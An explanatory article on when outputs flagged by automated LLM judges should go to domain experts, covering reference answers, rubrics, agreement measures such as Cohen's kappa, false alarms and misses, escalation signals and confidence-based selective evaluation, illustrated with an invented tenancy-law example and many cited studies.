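# Sending flagged LLM outputs to domain experts: why automated scores need human review and what reviewers need to see

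## What does it mean to send a flagged output to an expert?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that respond to text with text, such as answers to medical questions, legal memos or code. The companies that build them, and the hospitals, law firms and software teams that use them, need to know how often the outputs are right. They usually measure this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. One run can produce thousands of outputs, and few teams have time to read them all, so software does most of the scoring and subject experts review a selection.

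In the second step, expert review, a physician, lawyer or engineer reads an output that looks doubtful, decides whether it is acceptable, and writes down why. The ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes automated scores as possible early indicators of where human or expert input is necessary. Using scores this way helps a team spend scarce reviewing time well.

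### The path of one output

In an invented example, a tenant asks an LLM how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The model answers two months. The benchmark's reference answer, the expected output its makers wrote in advance, is one month. A second LLM compares the two and gives the model's answer 1 out of 5, with the reason that it "contradicts the reference". The record leaves out two facts that matter: the law changed after the reference was written, and the tenant never said which country the flat is in.

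The second model is an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to score or compare another model's outputs. The judge's rationale is the reason it gives for a score. Developers do not always need a judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also describes graders made of ordinary code, which check an output against an answer key or run it against software tests. These graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid answers in a form the developer did not expect.

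The developer then sets a rule for when to add a flag, a mark that an output or a benchmark question needs a closer look. The rule might flag every score of 2 or lower. Disagreement among judges can also lead to a flag. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five LLM judges scored a coaching program for dental hygiene students, and one reported hallucinations (invented statements) that no other judge found. Somebody has to look at the responses to learn whether that judge was right.

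A routing rule then assigns the case to a reviewer. The tenant's question would go to a housing lawyer, who reads the material, reaches a verdict and records it next to the score. Some projects use several reviewers per case. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and AI agents work together, two reviewers independently label each sampled item using the judge's rubric, and a third settles any disagreement.

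The lawyer has to record whether the output is acceptable and what caused the flag. Without the cause, a developer knows whether to count the output as a failure but not what to fix.

### Reference answers, rubrics and pairwise comparison

The tenancy judge scored against a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write this set-up as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the judge receives a question q, a reference r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v. "Correct" here means that c agrees with r. If r is out of date, a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will mark an up-to-date answer wrong.

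Judges do not always follow those instructions. When Lee and colleagues replaced the references for a set of science questions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at marking against the supplied reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. They attribute this drop to the judge's reliance on what it had learned in training. GPT-5 lost only about two points. An older judge might therefore have passed the tenant's answer by disregarding the stale reference, but that result would have been lucky and hard to audit. A newer judge that sticks to its references will reproduce their mistakes more faithfully, so reference quality matters more as judges improve.

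A rubric replaces the single expected answer with written criteria and, in some cases, a scale. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric scoring, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. Each criterion has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of the criteria the output meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total positive weight.

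An invented rubric for the tenant's question gives 3 points for stating the notice period in force, 2 for naming the place whose law the answer applies, and 1 for telling the tenant how to contest the increase. The bare answer "two months" earns at most 3 of 6 points, a score of 0.5. But nobody can assess the first criterion without knowing where the tenant lives. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge return "cannot assess" in such cases and leave the developer to decide how that verdict affects the score. If the software skips the criterion, the answer earns 0 of the remaining 3 points, and its score falls from a possible 0.5 to 0.

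In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. If another model had replied that the notice period depends on the country and asked the tenant which one applies, a sensible judge would prefer that reply to "two months". This method can rank answers very well. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, describes a test in which practising attorneys judged answers written at three quality levels. Their pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with only 0.15 for their rubric scores. The quality levels were produced artificially, by prompting, so the gap may be smaller with real answers.

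However, pairwise results are hard to use for deciding whether a particular output needs an expert, because both outputs in a comparison may be good or both may be wrong. Nagl raises a related objection for exams, that a preference alone doesn't give reasons tied to criteria or a grade that still holds when the comparison group changes.

A judge can also combine these methods, for example by using a reference and a rubric together or by comparing two answers with a rubric.

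### Five causes of the same flag

A developer who sees only the score of 1 out of 5 and the words "contradicts the reference" could be looking at any of five situations.

| Cause of the flag | What it would mean in the tenancy case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | The tenant lives where one month is still the rule | Let the low score stand; change the model, its instructions or the documents it searches |
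| The reference is wrong | Two months is now the law, and the reference predates the change | Correct and date the reference; rescore every output marked against it |
| The judge misread the case | The full reference gives one month for older notices and two for newer ones, and the judge used only the first half | Change the judge's prompt or the judge model; rerun it on similar cases |
| The criterion is unclear | The judge's instruction is to score "accuracy", with no word on whether that means the reference or current law | Rewrite the criterion; mark the affected outputs again |
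| The question lacks needed information | Without a place and a date, no single number is right | Add the place and date, or accept a request for them as a correct response |

Every row ends in the same score with the same rationale. To tell the rows apart, a reviewer has to look at the statute, the date of the reference, the full text that the judge received, and the wording of the judge's instructions. The rationale helps a little, since it shows that the complaint concerns the notice period and not, say, the tone. It is also accurate, because the answer does contradict the reference, but deciding whether that is a fault in the answer requires knowledge of housing law.

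The causes can also overlap. In the tenancy case at least two apply, because the reference is outdated and the question is incomplete. The example is invented, but there is a similar rule in real life. Under the UK government's guidance *Rent increases*, private landlords must give at least two months' notice from 1 May 2026, in England only. A notice that a landlord served on the old form before that date is still valid. A housing lawyer would therefore want to know where the flat is and when the landlord served the notice before calling "two months" right or wrong.

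Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that for legal questions in general, the same answer can deserve different labels when the jurisdiction or date changes, so they want every benchmark item to record both. In their example, someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A 30-day rule for appeals exists, but it does not apply here because another provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A check that the cited rule is real and on topic would pass the wrong answer of 30 days.

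*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models, in English and in Chinese, on 60 questions about public rules and services that didn't name a place. When told to give a single best answer, the models assumed a US framework in 74.5% of their responses to the English questions. Whoever writes a reference answer may assume a different country without noticing, and the resulting "error" is then a mismatch between the two assumptions.

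Outdated reference answers are also common enough to worry about. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the questions with changeable answers in five older benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date by July 2025. These figures are approximate because their automated search for current facts was right only about nine times in ten.

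Guessing the cause of a low score is risky because the wrong fix can do damage. If a developer assumes that the output is wrong and trains the model towards the reference, the model learns repealed law. If the developer only changes the reference to "two months", the benchmark still penalises a model for asking which country the tenant lives in. Adding more judges doesn't identify the cause either, because five judges with the same outdated reference will probably all give low scores. As DeShong and colleagues point out, LLM judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate.

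Expert review can change a published score substantially. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes to the test and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from each change.

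### False alarms, misses and agreement

Flagging can produce false alarms, where an expert finds the flagged output acceptable, and misses, where nobody flags a faulty output. If the tenant lives in England and received the notice in June 2026, the flag on "two months" is a false alarm, but it was still worth the lawyer's time because it exposed a bad reference.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports real false alarms of a similar kind. When marking answers to Korean legal questions, its judge tended to fail responses that were more specific than a concise official reference. (The paper calls these false negatives and calls misses false positives, because it counts a correct answer as the positive result.) Nagl reports misses from Poland, where an LLM judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the official examiners had failed with scores of 8 to 37.

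Developers check how often a judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails outputs by having an expert mark the same outputs and comparing the results. In the invented example below, a judge and an expert have each marked 100 outputs pass or fail.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. They agree on 70 passes and 10 fails out of 100 outputs, so it is 80%. A judge that passed everything without reading it would still reach 78%, because the expert passes 78 of these outputs.

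Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The judge passes 82% of outputs and the expert passes 78%, so by chance both would pass 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.6396 of them and both would fail 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.0396, which gives p_e = 0.6792. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.6792) / (1 − 0.6792), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of exactly 0.

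The gap between raw agreement and kappa depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. Rao and Callison-Burch found that two LLM judges agreed on 78.5% of their verdicts about AI research reports, slightly less than in the invented table, yet kappa was 0.53. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, compared with 68% in the table, where most verdicts are passes. In another of their tests, a judge matched the reference labels for factual accuracy 87.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.642.

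Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are false alarms or misses. If every judge "fail" raises a flag, the table contains 8 false alarms among 18 flagged outputs, and the judge misses 12 of the 22 faulty outputs, more than half. If the 8 and the 12 were swapped, agreement would still be 80% and kappa would still be 0.38, but the judge would miss 8 faulty outputs instead of 12. For a tool that gives medical advice, that difference may matter more than anything else in the table, so the four counts belong next to the kappa score.

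The table also assumes that the expert marked all 100 outputs. In routine use, the expert would see only the 18 flagged ones and could count the false alarms but not the misses. Finding the misses requires reviewing some of the unflagged outputs too.

The expert's grade is also only a judgement. Nagl calls agreement with human graders evidence of a good score, not proof, partly because the humans disagree among themselves. In the tenancy case, agreement would also be misleading if the reviewer marked from the same outdated reference as the judge without looking up the law, because both would fail the answer "two months".

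## How often do automated judges and experts disagree, and why?

Published agreement rates between LLM judges and experts range from slightly above chance to as high as the rate between two experts. Much of that variation comes from what the judge has to decide. Choosing the better of two counselling answers takes professional judgement, whereas checking whether a memo mentions a particular tax rule mostly takes careful reading. A judge's 65% agreement with experts is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other.

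### Judging whole answers

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then a common choice of judge, with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice in each field and had two other models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answer them. The experts and GPT-4 then picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. These rates rose to 68% and 64% when the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field. The experts agreed with each other more often, 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

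A gap of 11 points in dietetics may look modest, but it looks larger in terms of kappa. With chance agreement at 50%, the judge's 64% becomes 0.28 and the dietitians' 75% becomes 0.50. The judge therefore had only a little more than half of the experts' agreement beyond chance. (If one model's answers won most of the comparisons, chance agreement was higher and both values are too generous.)

In a follow-up, ten lay users per field, recruited online, compared the same pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Telling it to act as an expert lowered that figure to 76%. So the judge's choices tended to match the preferences of people without training in the field rather than vary erratically. This may be because developers tune models on ratings from such people, though Szymanski and colleagues did not test that explanation.

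Agreement also varied by criterion. When asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 without the expert instruction agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time but with the dietitians only 56%. When asked which answer was clearer, it agreed with the psychologists 70% of the time without the expert instruction and 40% with it. Each figure rests on roughly ten questions, so it is weak evidence about any one criterion. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its 64% is not a sound estimate for a current judge.

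The gap has been much larger in exam marking. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of LLMs on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part asks candidates to draft a judgment on a set of facts. The exam committee and GPT-4o both marked the LLMs' drafts, and GPT-4o had the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case. GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed, which are the three Polish judgments Nagl reports.

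| Points (judge / committee) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions, out of 30 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Analysis of the facts, out of 30 | 27 / 5 | 27 / 8 | 25 / 4 |
| Style and language, out of 10 | 8 / 7 | 8 / 7 | 8 / 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 88 / 37 | 90 / 30 | 85 / 8 |

The judge and the committee nearly agreed about the language in GPT-4.1's draft. Of the 51 points between their totals, 50 came from legal provisions and factual analysis, which need a legal expert to assess.

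Raising the pass mark would not correct this judge's scores, because it was not uniformly generous. The committee scored GPT-4.1's draft and that of Bielik, a small Polish model, 29 points apart, while the judge scored them 3 points apart. The judge also ranked Claude's draft first, whereas the committee preferred GPT-4.1's. Three texts from one exam can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a judge given the right answer and the right criteria may still fail to apply them to a long legal argument.

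### Judging one criterion at a time

Automated judges do much better when experts break the grading into small pieces beforehand. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) collected 1,100 realistic finance and law questions from 182 professionals, who also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. The instructions asked for criteria that each cover exactly one point, can be marked true or false, and contain all the information needed to do so. For example, a criterion requiring the response to identify a filing deadline would state the deadline.

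To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLMs mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against every criterion on 101 of the tasks. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.603 and 0.605, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts less, with an average kappa of 0.535.

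They also report macro F1, a score that gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. For each verdict, such as "met" or "not met", F1 is

F1 = 2a / (2a + d)

where a is the number of cases in which both raters gave that verdict and d is the number in which they disagreed. Macro F1 is the average over the verdicts. On this measure the two experts came out slightly ahead, with 0.813 against 0.801 and 0.802 for the two better judges. Differences this small, pointing in opposite directions on two measures, are best read as a tie.

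HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, applies the same method to 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. Its automated grader has a reported macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. The invented table of 100 outputs in the previous section gives a similar score. The judge and the expert agreed on 70 passes and 10 fails and disagreed on 20 outputs, so F1 is 140/160 = 0.875 for passes and 20/40 = 0.50 for fails, and macro F1 is about 0.69. That judge missed 12 of the 22 faulty outputs. The HealthBench grader may well do better on the failures that matter, but a macro F1 of around 0.7 is compatible with a miss rate that high.

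### What a tie with a disagreeing pair of experts is worth

A kappa of 0.589 means that the experts themselves gave different verdicts on roughly one criterion in five, if they marked about half of the criteria as met. A judge that ties with them agrees with an expert only about as often as a second expert does. That is a decent argument for using the judge if a team would have accepted a second expert's marks on such criteria without checking them.

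If a judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, that is only limited evidence that the judge is right. Suppose that two experts and a judge mark 100 criteria, and each gets 10 wrong, with no overlap. Every pair then disagrees on exactly 20 criteria. But the experts' errors might be slips scattered over all kinds of criteria, while the judge's ten errors all concern drug doses. A discussion between the experts would clear up most of their slips but not the judge's errors, because the experts already agree on those ten criteria. Average kappa does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at the criteria on which both experts contradict the judge and see whether they have something in common.

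The comparison also covers only what the criteria mention. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria in PRBench as valid, but this doesn't show that the criteria cover every serious mistake a response could contain.

Some claims of parity also come from comparing judges with the average of several humans, but humans only with one another. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges score 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three humans had scored the same answers. On whether an answer did what the question asked, the average correlation between two humans was 0.474, while the judges' average correlation with a single human was 0.418. When the researchers instead compared the judges with the mean of all three humans, the correlation rose to 0.519, which made the judges seem better than people.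 Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual raters, so the mean is easier to match than any one person's scores. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their judges with each expert separately.

### Judges that agree with each other

The same study in Indian languages is a good reason to be careful about replacing expensive experts with several automated judges and trusting them when they agree. Its human raters represent the general public rather than a profession, but the pattern also matters for expert review.

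| Average correlation | Two judges | Two humans | A judge and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two criteria, two judges agree with each other about as well as two humans do, but a judge and a human agree much less. Judges that were simply noisy would not agree with each other so well, so they seem to be responding to something that people care less about. On task quality, where an answer either meets the stated requirements or doesn't, agreement between judges and humans reaches 88% of the level between humans, compared with 58% and 66% on the other two criteria.

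A second dataset, on community health, has an even wider gap. Automated judges choosing the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with the human labels, over 2,430 pairs. The dataset merges its human annotators into a single reference, so there is no human-human kappa for comparison, and some of the gap may be due to noise in the labels.

Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that what the judges have in common comes from overlapping training data and similar tuning methods. Adding more judges moved the panel's average closer to what they had in common, but no closer to the human scores. Training three open models on human ratings didn't fix this either. Their scores varied about a third as much as the human scores before training and slightly more than the human scores afterwards, so the models had learned to use the whole scale. But their correlation with the human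 scores stayed low because they hadn't learned to rank the answers as people did.

Running one judge several times also tests only whether its verdicts are consistent, not whether they are correct. A judge that applies the wrong rule about notice periods can return the same wrong verdict on every run.

### False alarms

Few studies report the counts needed to separate false alarms from misses. *Beyond Case Law* reports them for GPT-4o's grading of its own answers to questions about Korean fire-safety rules.

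| Share of answers | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge failed 37.9% of the answers. Human raters accepted about 28% of the answers it failed, or 10.8% of all answers. The raters rejected 28% of all answers, and the judge passed only about one in thirty of those, or 0.9% of all answers. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74.

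If every answer the automated judge failed had gone to an expert, more than a quarter of the answers the expert reviewed would have been acceptable. That extra review seems reasonable for safety rules about sprinklers and fire exits, given that the judge missed so few bad answers.

The human raters, however, were two of the researchers, who were not legal experts. They had the fire agency's official answer and the relevant provisions, and they agreed very well with each other (kappa 0.88). But the disputed answers often went into more detail than the official answer, and a non-lawyer may not notice when the extra detail is wrong. A fire-safety lawyer might have agreed with the judge on some of these answers, which would lower the share of false alarms and raise the judge's accuracy.

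GPT-4o was also the judge in the Polish exam, where it was far too generous, whereas in the Korean study it was too strict. The tasks were very different. In one, the judge compared a short answer with a short official answer and scored it 1 or 0. In the other, it awarded points for a long document under eight headings. One test is therefore not enough to show that a model is a lenient or strict judge in general.

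### Misses

Misses are harder to count because someone has to know about the error beforehand. For *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the errors themselves. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had another model insert one mistake into each answer without changing the rest. The mistakes came from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study, which clinicians had helped to revise. An LLM grader then scored the original and the altered answer against the benchmark's own rubric.

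The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, in which the altered answer contained a medical error but got the same score as the original. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose got the same score as the safe version.

Farrow and colleagues summarize the results with a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher than the altered one, plus half the share of ties. It is 1 if the error always lowers the score and 0.5 if the error never affects it. HealthBench, the best of the three, reached 0.599, so the share of pairs the original won was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share the altered answer won. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with about two criteria per question instead of HealthBench's eleven, was close to 0.5.

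Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assessed how serious the planted errors were in 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers on each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements were about errors such as overconfidence and invented evidence, which affect how much a reader trusts the advice more than the advice itself. The reviewers had little doubt that wrong doses and wrong thresholds were serious, and these were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often.

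These results can be consistent with the parity in PRBench, because a grader can agree with physicians on every criterion and still miss the overdose if no criterion mentions the dose. A better grader can't do much about a gap in the rubric. When Farrow and colleagues rescored 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with two 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, a tie was still the most common result.

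The experiment is limited because real errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, and because nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. A tie is less surprising if the original already contained a mistake.

Catching more of these errors tends to produce more false alarms. In a further test on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, the researchers used software that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also marked claims in 55.3% of the original answers as unsupported. Some of those may be real mistakes by o3, and an expert would have to check them to find out how many.

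### Why judges get it wrong

Judges often struggle to grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves, a problem that Krumdick and colleagues examine in *No Free Labels* (2025). A detailed rubric can partly remedy this. Farrow and colleagues gave three graders of different strength 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. The graders' results differed a lot when they used a general rubric with criteria like factual accuracy, because each had to rely on what it knew. But when the rubric listed the expected facts, the weaker graders did nearly as well as the strongest.

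In the detailed rubrics, most of this came from the criteria that named specific facts. Without those criteria, the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. This is also the most likely reason judges can match experts in PRBench, where the professionals had already put their knowledge into the criteria. A judge with a good rubric relies on the expertise written into it, and doesn't have that help on points the rubric's writers didn't think of.

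Judges also tend to reward detail, which causes errors that have little to do with missing facts. In the explanations collected by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 often treated the more comprehensive answer as the clearer one. The dietitians and psychologists liked useful detail, but they also wanted answers that a client could take in. One psychologist preferred a short answer because a longer one might needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the Polish exam, the judge gave its highest mark to the longest text, Claude's draft of more than 3,500 words. This is consistent with a preference for length, but it could just as well be chance, since there were only three texts and the lead was two points.

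Polished writing can hide weak content from people too. Karp and colleagues report that even the examiners at first found the drafts convincing in form and saw the faulty reasoning only when they read closely. The judge's comments mostly reflected that first impression. Similarly, GPT-4's explanations in the dietetics and mental health study often repeated details from the answer, and they did not flag advice that the experts considered harmful. One such answer told a person with a few vague symptoms what condition they probably had. Seeing the danger in that takes some experience with patients, because the answer was fluent and responded directly to the question.

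In pairwise comparisons, the order of the answers can influence the judge's verdict. Developers usually deal with this by randomising the order, as Szymanski and colleagues did. That stops the bias from favouring one model over the other, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first answer will agree with the experts half the time. Running each comparison again with the answers swapped shows which verdicts depend on the order.

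Researchers have also found that LLM judges favour text written by LLMs, and sometimes their own, but the evidence in the studies here is mixed. GPT-4o graded its own answers strictly in the Korean study, and in the Polish exam it gave Claude's draft a higher mark than the one by GPT-4.1, which is more closely related to it. Neither study was designed to measure self-preference, so they don't refute it, but self-preference can't be the main reason for the errors they found.

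Finally, judges often use only a small part of the scale. On the community health questions, the median untrained judge's scores varied less than half as much as the human scores, and the Polish judge scored all three drafts between 85 and 90. If a judge gives nearly everything a 4, a rule that flags scores of 2 or lower will send almost nothing to the experts, even if they would have failed many of those outputs.

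## Which outputs should go to an expert?

If only low-scoring outputs go to review, experts never see the faulty ones that the judge scored highly. Developers can combine the score with other signals, such as the judge's confidence and the harm a wrong answer could do.

| Reason for the flag | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | Faults the judge noticed | Faults the judge overlooked |
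| Score near the pass mark | Verdicts that a small scoring error would reverse | Large scoring errors |
| Low stated confidence | Cases where the judge admits doubt | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between runs or judges | Unstable verdicts and ambiguous cases | Mistakes that every run or judge makes |
| High stakes, whatever the score | Confident mistakes on dangerous subjects | Mistakes on subjects that nobody listed as dangerous |
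| Unfamiliar input | Questions unlike those experts have already checked | Familiar questions whose right answer has changed |

### Scores and confidence

A rule that sends experts only low-scoring outputs would have missed all three drafts in the Polish exam that Karp and colleagues describe, because the judge gave them all high marks. The same rule would have sent experts the drafts they liked best in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews by people and AI agents. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but the automated judge, a Qwen model, rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on the Elo scale used in chess.

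Flagging scores near the pass mark makes sense if the judge's errors are small. If the pass mark is 60 and the judge is never more than 5 points off, only scores from 55 to 65 can lead to the wrong verdict. But in the Polish exam the judge's scores were 51 to 77 points too high, so this rule would have missed those drafts as well.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in content moderation, where an LLM decides whether a text or video breaks a platform's rules. They sent a case to human reviewers when the model's probabilities for its two most likely labels were close. With GPT-4o mini and a set of English texts, this rule escalated 37% of the cases. Reviews and mistakes together cost an estimated $132, slightly more than the $127 for accepting the model's label every time.

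A developer can also ask the judge how sure it is. Researchers often measure how useful the reply is with AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked four open models for their confidence in pairwise verdicts from three benchmarks, and the AUROC was always between 0.45 and 0.50. It was higher, between 0.66 and 0.80, for the probabilities that the models assigned to the answers "A" and "B".

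A judge that reports 80% confidence in every verdict and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which verdicts to check. Llama 3.1 70B came close to this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of user preferences. It was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence was off by only 7 percentage points on average, yet the AUROC was 0.47.

Stated confidence may still be useful when combined with other signals. When Bachar and colleagues removed it from a method that used several signals, estimated costs rose by roughly 5–15%.

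### Disagreement, stakes and unfamiliar questions

Disagreement between judges is a useful sign of trouble, but it flags many cases and misses mistakes the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine LLM judges on 1,000 items. On 659 of them, some judges were right and others wrong, so flagging every disagreement would have sent about two thirds of the set to experts. All nine were wrong on another 51 items, and the rule would have missed any of these where they all gave the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The paper estimates that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges.

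High stakes can justify a review whatever the judge's score or confidence. A hospital might send every answer about children's drug doses to a pharmacist. This catches mistakes made with high confidence, including the wrong doses that medical rubrics often miss. But the pharmacist also has to read many answers that are fine, and may not have time to do so.

The stakes can also determine how much doubt a team accepts. If s is the estimated probability that the judge is right, a review is worth its cost when

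(1 − s) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a review costs $20 and an undetected error costs $200, the team should review every verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the error costs $20,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Bachar and colleagues also weigh errors against reviews, but they assume that every error costs the same and that a review costs about 64% as much as an error. They acknowledge that real costs vary with severity. In medicine, a serious error would cost far more than a review, so their settings would let too many errors through.

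Software can find unfamiliar inputs by turning each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and measuring how far a new case is from those experts have already checked. A tenant's question about notice periods would still look familiar by this measure after the law had changed, so a team also needs to know when rules and guidelines change.

Each signal has different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model on human-labelled cases to predict from several signals whether the LLM was right. For GPT-4o mini on the English texts, this cut escalations from 37% of cases to 16% and the estimated cost from $132 to $38. The gains were less consistent on short videos in 12 languages, and for two of the nine LLMs the combined method cost more than never asking for a review. A team therefore has to test such a method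 on its own cases, including a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

Unlike these signals, *selective evaluation* limits the share of errors among the verdicts that a team leaves to the judge. It accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold set using human-labelled cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a version for pairwise comparisons.

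The first step is to estimate the judge's confidence with "simulated annotators". The judge typically receives five prompts for each case, each containing five examples of one person's past choices. From each prompt, it predicts what that person would choose in the new case. Its confidence is the average probability of the winning answer. For example, if the five predictions give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, A wins with a confidence of 0.7.

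On general chat questions, this raised the AUROC of GPT-4 Turbo's confidence from 0.642, using the model's own probability for its answer, to 0.723. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.217 to 0.095. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain may have come from averaging over several different prompts. But on a set of summaries, random labels hardly improved the AUROC (from 0.731 to 0.734), while real ones raised it to 0.755.

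The next step is to choose the threshold on a set of human-labelled cases, usually 500 in the paper's tests. The software starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge and the humans disagree on the cases above it. It uses this count to calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. If the limit is no higher than the target, the software lowers the threshold a little and checks again. It stops when the limit exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed.

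If the judge's confidence in its verdict on a new case reaches the threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo, and left a case undecided only if none of the three reached its threshold. A team with access to experts would send them the undecided cases, though Jung and colleagues didn't send theirs to people.

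### The guarantee

The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

P(f(x) = y | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here f(x) is the judge's verdict on case x, y is the human majority's choice, c(x) is the judge's confidence and λ is the threshold. The team chooses α, the highest disagreement rate it will accept among the judge's verdicts. It also chooses δ, the risk that an unlucky set of labelled cases leads to too low a threshold.

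A small example shows where the upper limit comes from. Suppose a team fixes a threshold in advance, and the judge and the humans agree on all 29 labelled cases above it. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the chance of 29 agreements in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If the team labels 29 cases and finds no disagreement with the judge, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 10%, because a rate of 10% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If there is one disagreement, the team needs 46 cases to reach the same conclusion. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 cases without any disagreement. Only cases above the judge's confidence threshold count, so if one case in ten is above it, the team has to label about 290 cases to get 29 usable ones.

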